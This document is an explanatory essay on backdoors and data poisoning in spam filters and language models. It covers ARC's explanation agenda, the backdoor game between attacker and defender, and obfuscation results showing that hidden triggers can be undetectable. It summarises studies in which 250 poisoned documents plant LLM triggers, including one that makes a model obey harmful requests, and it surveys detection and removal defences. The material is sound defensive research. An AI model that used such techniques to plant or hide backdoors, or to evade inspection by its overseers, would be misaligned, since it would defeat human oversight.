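The basic matching sampling principle requires only that an explanation exists. In ARC's "train and explain" version, a second algorithm must produce the explanation in about as much time as training takes. It receives the same random choices as the training program and builds its explanation while the network learns.

This second algorithm would have the poisoner's key if training includes the step where the poisoner drew the key and labelled the emails, because the key would then be among the random choices the algorithm is given. If training begins when the defender loads a finished dataset, the algorithm would not have the key. The principle does not specify which description of a poisoned model is right, but only the second is realistic for the defender.

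*Returning to ARC* gives less than even odds to ARC's hope that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. A keyed rule shows how much harder explaining can be when the explainer starts late. The poisoner can choose a key with 128 coin tosses, while an outsider who has to search for it needs 10¹⁹ years.

No one has measured these costs for a real poisoned model. When *Competing with sampling* appeared, ARC believed it had a method that matched sampling for networks with random weights, and it had partial results for two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, its author says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

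### What an explanation may take for granted

An explanation can look short because it assumes the part that takes the most bits to describe. If we take the poisoned dataset, the training program and the seed as given, we can compute the weights, and the explanation needs no bits. If we take only the key as given, describing the 1,000 verdicts takes 20 bits instead of 148.

The former ARC researcher who described the diamond and the cameras, whom ARC identifies as David Matolcsi, worried about where such assumptions should stop. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American politics, and nobody expects to find that reason inside the network. Matolcsi calls facts like this empirical regularities, which we have to accept as brute facts about the data. But if we accept too many, we could also call it a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever someone asks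 it to, and an explanation that starts there doesn't help us detect a model that only pretends to behave well.

A search for explanations can also leave too little unexplained. A model may have learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without any theory that connects them. An algorithm that searched for the best explanation of the model's behaviour might use all its compute rediscovering gravity, which the model never used, and never reach the dangerous parts of that behaviour. Matolcsi knew of no method for directing the search to the right questions, and thought ARC was most likely to fail on this problem.

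ARC's reply came in 2026 from someone who had just returned to the organisation, almost certainly Paul Christiano, its executive director. According to the reply, an explanation may assume only facts about outside data, and the simpler those facts are, the better. For example, it is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", and a model stores it in a tiny share of its parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. No reasonable learning method would settle on the hypothesis that the world discards every situation in which the model would misbehave, though one could imagine such a world.

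Some data has no shorter explanation. Even under the reply, this is true if someone draws a function at random and publishes examples of its inputs and outputs.

The poisoner's key easily meets the standard of simplicity. Stating that "a few of the training emails carry labels computed by Vₖ" takes a couple of hundred bits, compared with 112 billion bits for a 7-billion-weight model. The key also comes from outside the network, as an election result does, so someone who has it may assume it and explain the rest. For that person, citing the adversary's choices succeeds as an explanation.

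A defender who tries to learn the relevant facts from the data would wrongly conclude that the poisoned labels have no shorter explanation, because the labels look random without the key.

This may do little harm if the secret could reach the network only through the labels. ARC plans to learn facts about the data by the same kind of training that produces the model, and hopes this will capture everything the model could have learned. By Kaneko's lemma, a rule that is too hard to learn from labels won't get into the network that way either. The plan has a gap if the adversary used another route, such as writing a key directly into the weights. That key would leave no trace in the data, so ARC couldn't assume it as a fact about the data. The explanation would then have to include the key as part of the network, which would add only 128 bits, but somebody would have to find it.

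Data poisoning also undermines ARC's reason for being lenient about data. Winer argues that training may have optimised a model to fool developers, so they shouldn't judge it from samples, but that they can safely learn about the world from samples because nothing has optimised the world to fool them. A footnote makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone chooses some of the facts in a dataset in order to mislead.

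### A question that contains the secret

ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle had a loophole, because an explanation could just include the network's average output. ARC closed it by requiring the estimator to answer many random questions about the network from the same explanation. The estimator only has to be accurate on average, because a question might contain a complicated program of its own, which an explanation written beforehand could not cover.

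The 2026 reply to Matolcsi quantifies this exception. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation with about a trillion parameters that can answer typical questions. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

A trigger can be that kind of question. Suppose each email has a 128-bit code in its footer, and the question is how often the filter passes emails with a given code. The filter passes every email with one secret code and half the emails with any other code. An explanation that leaves out the backdoor gives the right answer for all codes but one, so the average squared error from the omission is less than 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. With 10,000 runs, ARC's standard allows an average squared error of about 0.000025, so the explanation easily meets the standard without mentioning the backdoor.

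To answer the remaining question correctly, the explanation needs one more piece of advice, the secret 128-bit string that is the exceptional code. This is short enough to include, since 128 bits is tiny compared with a trillion parameters. ARC also says that it wants an explanation to capture all of a model's learned structure, which would include the code. But testing the explanation on random questions would almost never reveal that the code was missing, whereas the adversary knows exactly which question to ask.

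The same is true of a keyed rule. Once V is known, the question "How often does the filter pass spam that satisfies Vₖ?" takes 128 bits to specify, and anyone who can specify it could probably answer it by testing a few such emails.

Other secrets don't have to appear in the explanation. ARC mentions a model that does something catastrophic when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly factored it, so nobody can test the model on the trigger. An explanation could still state the complete trigger rule in a line or two without giving the factors, and anyone could check a proposed trigger by multiplication.

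## Whether a defender can find the explanation without the secret

A planted rule and its 128-bit key are a short explanation of the filter's verdicts, and anyone who has the key can check it quickly. Finding the key is much harder. Suppose a defender had a fast method that could take any Vₖ's verdicts on the 1,000 borderline emails and return a key that fits. At most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of verdicts come from a key, so a list made by tossing coins has a fitting key with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁷². The method would succeed on keyed lists and almost never on random ones, so it would be a fast test for telling them apart. Cryptographers design keyed functions to rule out such a test, so a defender cannot feasibly work out the explanation from the verdicts, even though it is only a few lines long.

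This argument covers a defender who sees only emails and verdicts. A defender who has the network can also inspect its weights, and could find the key if it were stored there in readable form. We still need to know whether an adversary can hide the explanation from someone who inspects every weight.

### The backdoor game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a fixed class F of functions that take an n-bit input and return 0 or 1, such as all the filters that one network design can represent.

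1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D.
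5. The defender says which of the two pairs they have.

The defender also wins if f* does not meet the requirements in step 3. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The defender only has to judge one given input, because finding a backdoor in the model itself can be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoored classifiers that no efficient test can tell from honest ones, even with the weights. They also showed that an adversary can backdoor any model so that an efficient defender who lacks the key and can only query the model cannot find a single input where it differs from the clean one. A defender may therefore be unable to tell whether a filter has a backdoor, but still be able to tell whether a particular email is triggering one.

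Step 2 doesn't let the attacker choose the trigger, although a real spammer would. An attacker who could choose it could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input where they differ, and call either function the original. The defender would have no basis for preferring one.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose each function in F returns 1 on exactly one string, and D is uniform. An attacker who saw the trigger x* before choosing f could pick the f that returns 1 on x*, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random string. The defender could then only guess which pair they had, because either way they would see a function that returns 1 on one random string and, almost always, an input that isn't that string. The attacker would have removed a backdoor that f already had instead of inserting one. Drawing x* after the attacker chooses f and before they choose f* prevents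 this.

The rule makes the attacker weaker than a real poisoner. A defender who loses the game would therefore also lose to an attacker who could choose the trigger, but a method that wins the game might fail against a real spammer.

### Defence with unlimited computing time

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Consider filters that block an email when its length exceeds some limit. By moving the limit, we can block or pass any single email. But for two emails of different lengths, no limit blocks the shorter one and passes the longer one, so the VC dimension is 1. According to the Alignment Research Center, the VC dimension for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

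Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited time can win almost every game exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The lowest possible failure rate is roughly a constant times dε, and it never exceeds one half, the failure rate of guessing.

An attack using d inputs that F can label in every way shows why the defender can't do better. The attacker makes the inputs equally likely, labels them by coin toss, and flips the label of one drawn at random as the trigger. The altered labels are just as random as the original ones, so the defender learns nothing from them. This requires ε to be at least 1/d. With a smaller ε, the attacker can give d − 1 of the inputs probability ε each and put the remaining probability on the last one. The attack then works only if the trigger is among the d − 1, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε.

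To win, the defender draws m − 1 inputs from D, labels them with the suspect function f*, and uses a learning method to predict the label of the input they were given. A theorem of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth guarantees that a suitable method has an error rate of at most d/m. If f* agrees with the clean function f on all the sampled inputs, the defender is predicting f's label. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from f*'s label for the given input.

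A larger sample gives the learner more information but is also more likely to include an altered label. If the sample size m is about 1/(5ε), each sample has at most a one in five chance of including one. Because the samples are independent, altered labels are very unlikely to decide the vote after enough repetitions. For example, with d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, m is about 200,000 and the learner's error rate is at most 0.5%. The proof's bounds then imply that the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

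For a filter with 7 billion weights, ε would need to be well below one in 7 billion. A backdoor that fires on one email in 2¹²⁸ easily meets this condition, so the rarity that hides the backdoor from ordinary testing makes it easier to catch this way. But the defender learns only that retrained filters treat one email differently from the suspect filter, and nothing about the adversary's rule.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't use learning and works almost as well. It averages the answers of many functions close to the suspect one. Both defences work because a function that differs from f on so few inputs is unusual among the functions close to it.

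A spammer who could choose the trigger could get around the vote. The d/m guarantee holds only on average over D, so the spammer could look for an email that retrained filters tend to misclassify anyway. The majority vote would then match the backdoored filter's output.

### Defence in a reasonable time

The learning method behind the d/m guarantee takes exponential time, but some classes have faster methods. A class is efficiently learnable, in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, if a polynomial-time algorithm can take labelled examples from any distribution and, with high probability, return a program whose error is below any level we choose. Using such an algorithm in the vote gives an efficient defence if ε is small enough. The proof uses about 920 votes to keep the voting part of the error below 1%.

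Kaneko's result that labels alone can install only learnable rules suggests that a defence of this kind will often be available against an adversary limited to labels. It doesn't guarantee one, because the clean filter must also be learnable under every distribution the attacker might choose.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues take 2ⁿ functions chosen at random. Any two of them almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f and the defender wins by default. But nobody can learn these functions efficiently, because the values already seen don't help predict the next one.

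An extended version lets the attacker plant a backdoor by allowing each function one exceptional input, which is stored openly in its description. The defender then only has to look up whether the given input is the exception. The defender can therefore read the explanation of the backdoor in the description, even though the rest of the function remains unlearnable.

These examples are contrived, and running the functions requires either an idealised source of random answers or an exponentially large table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary keyed functions would also work. They don't have a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they suggest circuits with only a few layers of gates as a candidate.

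Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching left or right, until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can run the given tree once on the input and flag it if the leaf is unusually deep.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, and the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and one at depth k in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit tested along either path reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it. There are at most j + k such bits, so the trees disagree on at least 2^(−(j+k)) of all inputs. That fraction can't exceed 2⁻⁶⁰, so j + k is at least 60 and at least one of the two leaves is at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability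 at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the tree computes its answer and doesn't need the tree's answers on other inputs. In ARC's account of how its projects fit together, mechanistic defences serve as explanations. The deep leaf explains something, since it shows that the tree tests an unusually long list of bits before treating this input differently.

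Such signs can disappear when the same function is written differently. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. When the formula runs on random inputs, every gate still receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender who looks for gates in rare states would find nothing. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is almost never active, but the defender has to know which rewriting to use.

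### Where efficient defence fails

For general circuits, the attacker can ensure that no rewriting the defender could feasibly find will help. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender wins the game noticeably more than half the time, even if the backdoored circuit differs from the original on only one input. An indistinguishability obfuscator hides which of two equally large, equivalent circuits it was given, and cryptographers have constructed one from well-studied assumptions.

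The original circuit in the proof computes a keyed function whose one-bit answers look random. The backdoored circuit gives the opposite answer on the trigger. Someone with the key could tell which circuit they had by computing the correct answer for the given input and comparing it with the circuit's answer. To a defender without the key, 0 and 1 look equally plausible as the correct answer, and the theorem implies that studying the gates doesn't help.

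"This circuit computes the function with key K, except on x*" is a complete description of the backdoor. For 256-bit inputs, the key and the trigger together take 512 bits. But no efficient method can extract them from the circuit. If one could, a defender would run it on the circuit they received and win the game by checking whether the description listed the given input as an exception. Someone who had both the description and the obfuscator's random choices could verify the description by rebuilding the circuit.

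The scrambled reversible circuits would be in this position if their scrambling gives the same guarantee. An efficient method that always recovered the original template would also distinguish scrambled versions of two equally large templates that compute the same function, which the guarantee rules out. A defender therefore could not feasibly recover the template and coins that make up the adversary's advice string.

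An adversary who can edit the weights can also hide the triggers. In the construction by Draguns and colleagues, even a defender with all the weights cannot feasibly produce a trigger.

The circuit theorem doesn't transfer directly to a spam filter, because it requires an original function whose answers look random, so that nobody without the key can judge what they should be. Anyone can see that an advertisement for fake watches is spam, which gives the defender of a spam filter information that the defender in the game lacks. Training would also have to produce the mechanism, and the Alignment Research Center considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the circuit in the proof.

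### Learning the explanation alongside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to build a network's explanation during training, so that it doesn't have to search the finished network for one. Paul Christiano, writing for ARC in 2022, argued that finding an explanation should be no harder than finding the model. In the simplest version of the argument, someone finds a model with b bits of weights by trying all 2ᵇ possibilities. If the model's behaviour has an explanation of at most b bits, and we can quickly test whether an explanation is good, then trying every explanation takes no longer than finding the model did.

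Nobody trains large models this way, so Christiano extends the argument to local search, which makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that lower the loss. The comparison then has to hold at every step, so whenever a small change improves the model, an equally small or smaller change must be enough to update the explanation. He thinks that if this works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

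A keyed rule shows why finding the explanation has to be as fast as training. A short key isn't necessarily easy to find, even for someone who has the finished model. Trying every 128-bit key would take far less time than trying every setting of the weights, but gradient descent doesn't try every setting. It finds good weights in a practical number of steps because each small change shows whether it is going in the right direction. A search for the key gets no such guidance if V is a good keyed function, because a guess with one wrong bit fits the verdicts no better than a random guess.

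Christiano raised a different problem, which is that an explanation can be longer than the model it explains. His example is Conway's game of life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to state. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers two sensors on a diagonal, A and B, and examines how often activity at A is followed by activity at B 100 steps later. This sequence occurs far more often than a naive calculation predicts, because gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, pass through one sensor and then the other. A rough argument based on gliders gives a rate of about 0.004% per step. Another correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would take more bits to describe than the rule.

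His answer is to count computation as well as size. Gliders produce a strong correlation only because the grid is large enough for them to appear often by chance. Someone who uses as much computation to search random grids as the model uses to simulate them should find gliders just as quickly. So his conjecture counts the resources needed to run the model as well as those needed to find it. He has found no clear counterexample.

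This answer works for patterns that appear on their own when the model is run, but an adversary can choose a trigger that doesn't. Running the model then can't replace knowing how someone made it. If its cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem about the backdoor game is a counterexample to the conjecture for an explainer who has only the finished circuit. But Christiano proposes searching for the explanation while the model is being found, and an explainer who watched the attacker build the circuit would see the key.

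ARC later gave obfuscation as a reason to monitor training. Michael Winer of ARC writes that if an adversary could obfuscate a network's weights, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's approach is instead to record each new structure as it forms during training, so that every fact the model learns also goes into the advice string. Winer believes that cryptography makes it infeasible to extract all these facts from a finished model, but that extracting them during training is probably possible.

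In a 2024 talk, Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, reached a similar conclusion from the backdoor game. He suggested looking at the training data, and at the model during training, to see when a backdoor is inserted.

However, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mainly concerned with models that learn to deceive without anyone planting the behaviour. In ARC's analogy, the training process corresponds to the attacker, so a full record of training is also a full record of the attack. A human poisoner draws the key and computes the labels outside the training process, so the defender's record doesn't include those steps.

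### When the defender runs the training

A defender who trains the filter can run an explaining algorithm from the first step. If they saved the data, the program and all the random choices, they can also repeat the training later and run the algorithm then. Under the time limit in ARC's "train and explain" principle, running the algorithm alongside training would roughly double the computation. For the two-layer networks it has partly solved, ARC believes it can learn the necessary advice in parallel with gradient descent. No one knows whether an explaining algorithm can keep up with the training of a large network.

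If the secret could enter only through the labels, the explainer should be able to find the explanation without the poisoner's notes. It is less clear whether it can when the poisoner uses the key to choose the inputs. In Pérez-Guijarro's construction, an efficient algorithm can recover the key from the chosen inputs, but a neural network might learn such a rule without storing the key in any form that an explainer could recognise. ARC hopes that each training step adds so little structure that the explainer can describe it before the next step adds more, but nobody has proved this.

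The record also has to start before the key is planted. A defender who downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it can record only the fine-tuning. If the downloaded weights already contained a key, it would be present from the first step of the record, and the defender would face the same problem as someone analysing a finished model.

It also matters who made the random choices. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attack on simple learning methods that tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the adversary then reveals those numbers. The client could repeat the training run and get the same weights without learning anything about the backdoor. A record from an untrusted trainer can therefore be complete and accurate and still leave out the secret. One remedy they discuss is for the client to supply the random numbers and require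 proof that the trainer used them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also doubt that data poisoning would produce backdoors as well hidden as theirs. They point to existing statistical tests for the traces that poisoned examples leave, which suggest that poisoning would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectability. Seeing the data therefore helps a defender even without the key.

### When only the weights arrive

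A defender who receives only a finished network can't observe its training, and a new run wouldn't recreate the original. They can still use the voting defence if they can draw typical inputs and the functions are learnable. They can also study the network's mechanism, which may work if nobody has tried to hide it. But the theorem about Boolean circuits, under its assumptions, rules out a method that works on every network, because these circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

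The Alignment Research Center has proposed studying a version of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation. The attacker in the circuit proof would lose this version because the record would contain the key. In practice, a poisoner has strong reasons to withhold such a record, and a defender who seizes the poisoner's computer has obtained the secret rather than worked it out.

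The table assumes that the defender holds the weights in every row, and that a planted rule may have entered by any route.

| What the defender has | What they can find | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Individual triggers, if triggers are rare and the functions are efficiently learnable; the mechanism, if it happens to be readable | The key, the trigger rule and whether there is a backdoor at all |
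| Weights and training data | The poisoned examples, mixed in with honest ones; a learnable rule, if the defender can pick out enough labelled triggers | Which examples are poisoned; a secret that entered through the random choices or the weights |
| A full record of their own training run | Every weight update; if ARC's hope is right, an account of all the structure that training added | How the poisoner chose the data; anything already present in downloaded starting weights |
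| The secret, including any random choices used to hide it | Whether a given input satisfies the trigger rule; for a planted circuit, a proof of what it computes | Which parts of a trained network carry out the rule |

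## What a defender can do knowing only that the data was poisoned

A defender who can't recover the key may still learn that an adversary poisoned the data. A contributor might confess, or an investigator might discover that someone tampered with a source of training emails. The defender then has a true historical explanation of the filter's odd behaviour, but no key, trigger or list of poisoned examples. The explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps with practical tasks, starting with finding those examples.

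### How few examples there may be to find

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

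The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

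The search therefore gets harder as datasets grow. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset holds roughly 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 is poisoned. A screening program that caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 155,000 clean ones. A person checking the flagged documents would read more than 600 clean ones for each poisoned one.

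But the defender can delete the whole pile without checking it. This removes a thousandth of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed. Even a program that caught only 60% of the poisoned documents would reduce 250 to 100. However, a defender who doesn't know how many documents the adversary planted can't tell when enough are gone.

These documents would also be easy to screen for because they are full of random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. Other attacks may be harder to detect. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to give a particular response to a prompt, though that response never appears in the training data.

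### Planted patterns and natural ones

A screening program also needs some way to recognise poison. Early defences assumed that poisoned examples look unlike the rest of the data and treated them as outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can't work in general, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender can't distinguish a planted pattern from the dataset's other features.

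They supported the claim with image classifiers. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and left the labels as "cat", so every poisoned photograph was plausible and correctly labelled. Adding a hat to another picture then made the trained model lean towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unaltered data answer "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) had already reported that networks trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most planted backdoors.

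These examples don't prove that every planted pattern has a natural double, but they show that a defence has to assume something about what poison is like. Knowing that the data was poisoned helps only a little, because it tells the defender that at least one pattern was planted but not whether it was the hats or the tennis balls. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out for their own backdoors, anyone can exploit a natural weakness like the tennis ball, but only people with the key can exploit a keyed rule. A defender without the key can't use this difference to tell the two apart.

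Khaddaj and colleagues showed how defences perform when their assumptions are wrong. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal activations. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that a model classified correctly, for three of the eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With no trigger and no defence, the models scored about 87%.

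| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% poisoned | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to pick the planted one over it.

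To measure a feature's strength without knowing the feature, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data and estimated how much each training example affects a model's output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another and deleted the 10% that appeared most often in such groups, or 20% for one heavily poisoned set. Across all eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

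The assumption failed once, when 5% of the examples were poisoned. Training subsets containing half the dataset already had so much poison that adding another poisoned example changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using subsets of 30% of the dataset instead fixed this.

This approach could in principle find examples of a keyed rule, because it depends on how examples affect one another and not on what a person can see in them. If training installed Vₖ, some of the poisoned emails must have helped the filter get others right. If the filter only memorised the poisoned emails, as Kaneko's models did with the dense rule, those emails reinforce one another little or not at all. The search would probably miss them, but there would be no general rule to remove. Nobody has tested this approach on keyed rules, and training 100,000 copies of a large language model is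 not feasible.

### Filtering and learning

A defender could try to skip the search for poisoned data by using a training method that poison can't affect. Manoj and Blum showed in 2021 that, under certain conditions, training this way is nearly the same problem as filtering out the poison.

In this setting, the defender knows which marks an adversary could add to an input without changing its true label, but not which one the adversary used. A classifier's robust loss is the share of examples that at least one of these marks makes it mislabel. The defender wants a classifier with low robust loss on new data.

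A filter that ignores marks will classify a poisoned message as spam, and training counts this as an error because the message is labeled "not spam". With enough poisoned messages, no filter can get a low robust loss on the whole training set. The defender can therefore train for low robust loss and check the result. If the loss is low, the filter resists every permitted mark, and if it is high, the dataset is corrupt. In a trial on handwritten digits, Manoj and Blum found that the robust loss in training rose with the share of poison.

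A defender who already knows the data was poisoned learns nothing from the second outcome and needs a filter. Manoj and Blum count a filter as successful if it keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a dataset on which low robust loss is possible, so it may leave in poisoned examples that do no harm. They prove that when at most a third of the data is poisoned, such a filter leads to a robust classifier. They also show that a learning method that tolerates a given share of poison can be turned into a filter that handles half that share, up to one sixth of the data. Both conversions work with a realistic amount of data, but they are computationally feasible only if minimising robust loss is feasible. This condition holds for linear classifiers with some simple kinds of mark.

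Knowing the possible marks is a demanding condition, and a defender who knows only that someone poisoned the data doesn't meet it. For a keyed rule that depends on the whole email, the list of possible marks would have to include every rewording that leaves spam recognisable as spam. Manoj and Blum note that their theorem about detecting corruption doesn't automatically cover deep networks, because the standard theory behind it doesn't explain why those networks do well on new data.

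### Retraining in separate parts

A defender who knows roughly how many examples are poisoned can protect against them without identifying any, by having separate models vote. Khaddaj and colleagues describe one such method, by Levine and Feizi, that trains each model on a separate part of the data.

A defender can sort the training emails into 1,001 parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the email itself, train one filter on each part and let the filters vote. Each email the adversary adds goes into one part, so it can corrupt only one filter. Suppose that without any poison, a message would get 800 votes for "spam" and 201 for "not spam". An adversary who adds 299 emails can switch at most 299 votes, which leaves "spam" ahead by 501 to 500. This holds whatever the added emails contain, so a secret key doesn't help the adversary. In general, m added examples can't change the result if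 the winning label leads by more than 2m votes.

The method reduces accuracy because each filter is trained on only about a thousandth of the data. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, many features that a model needs appear in only a few examples, so most of the parts will lack them. A defender who wants a competitive model can therefore guarantee protection only against small amounts of poison. The loss of accuracy would be severe for a language model. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 1,001 parts gives about 260 million tokens each, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with just 13 million parameters.

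The results on poisoned documents suggest a less demanding version of this defense, though without a guarantee. If the number of poisoned documents matters and their share doesn't, splitting the data into five parts would put about 50 of the 250 documents in each, half the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. Each part would have 52 billion tokens, enough to train a model of 2.6 billion parameters. An adversary who expected this could plant five times as many documents.

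A defender who knows only that the data was poisoned has no upper limit on the number of the adversary's examples, which can be large. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset. For the 155 million documents above, 0.27% would be over 400,000 documents. Knowing more about the data's history helps much more. For example, a defender who knows that the adversary used one contributor's account, but not whose, can keep each contributor's emails together in one part. The adversary then controls only one vote, however many emails the account supplied.

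### Catching triggers and counting them

If the filter is already in use, the defender may want to stop triggers as they arrive. The defender can use the run-time defences from the backdoor game without knowing that the filter has a backdoor, but a flagged email deserves more attention if somebody is known to have poisoned the data. If the defender also knows that the tampering began in March, for example, they can compare the filter with one trained on February's data, which is free of the tampering, and look at emails on which the two disagree.

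Guessing at the trigger is less promising. In the language-switching experiments by Souly and colleagues, a trigger made the model continue an English text in German, but similar-looking strings mostly had no effect, so a defender whose guess was close would usually see no sign of it. Kaneko says that in practice, known triggers come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or from studying past incidents. With enough known triggers, a defender can learn the rule behind them, provided the rule is learnable.

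A defender who knows the bad output can easily estimate how often the backdoor fires on ordinary traffic. If none of a million randomly chosen emails sets it off, the defender can say with 95% confidence that it fires on fewer than about three ordinary emails in a million. That figure doesn't limit the damage, because the adversary doesn't choose emails at random. They could send a thousand emails with the trigger tomorrow and get every one through. Knowing that the data was poisoned gives the defender reason to distrust past traffic as a guide, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. The number of poisoned examples doesn't either, since an adversary can use a trigger learned from 250 documents once or a million times.

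A backdoor is harder to detect if its bad output looks like an ordinary mistake. The defender could compare the suspect filter with one trained on clean data, but even two filters trained on clean data classify some emails differently. If they differ on one email in a hundred and the backdoor fires on one in a million, the defender would find 10,000 ordinary differences for each one caused by the backdoor.

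### Removing a backdoor by further training

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this on a 6.9-billion-parameter model after its language-switching backdoor had become almost perfectly reliable. Training for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, and one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they describe earlier findings on that as inconclusive. A defender who knows about the poisoning but can't trigger the backdoor also has no direct way to tell when it is gone.

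Another common method, fine-pruning, deletes the parts of a network that clean inputs use least and then retrains the rest. Such repairs usually reduce ordinary performance somewhat. *TARE* (2026) separates this loss into two parts by applying the same defence to a matching model that was never poisoned. Across eleven runs on a standard benchmark, the defence lowered the never-poisoned model's performance by 1.98 points. Removing the backdoor added 0.36 points to the loss, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another test, changing only the amount of clean data the defender had reduced the reported loss from fine-pruning to zero.

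*TARE* also corrects a flaw in its own experiments that is directly relevant to a defender who doesn't know the secret. The clean data used for the repair depended on which examples the attacker chose to poison, which made removal look unusually easy and reliable. Someone who has examples known to be clean already knows something about which ones are poisoned. A defender who knows only that the dataset was tampered with has to find clean examples somewhere else.

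### Removal without detection

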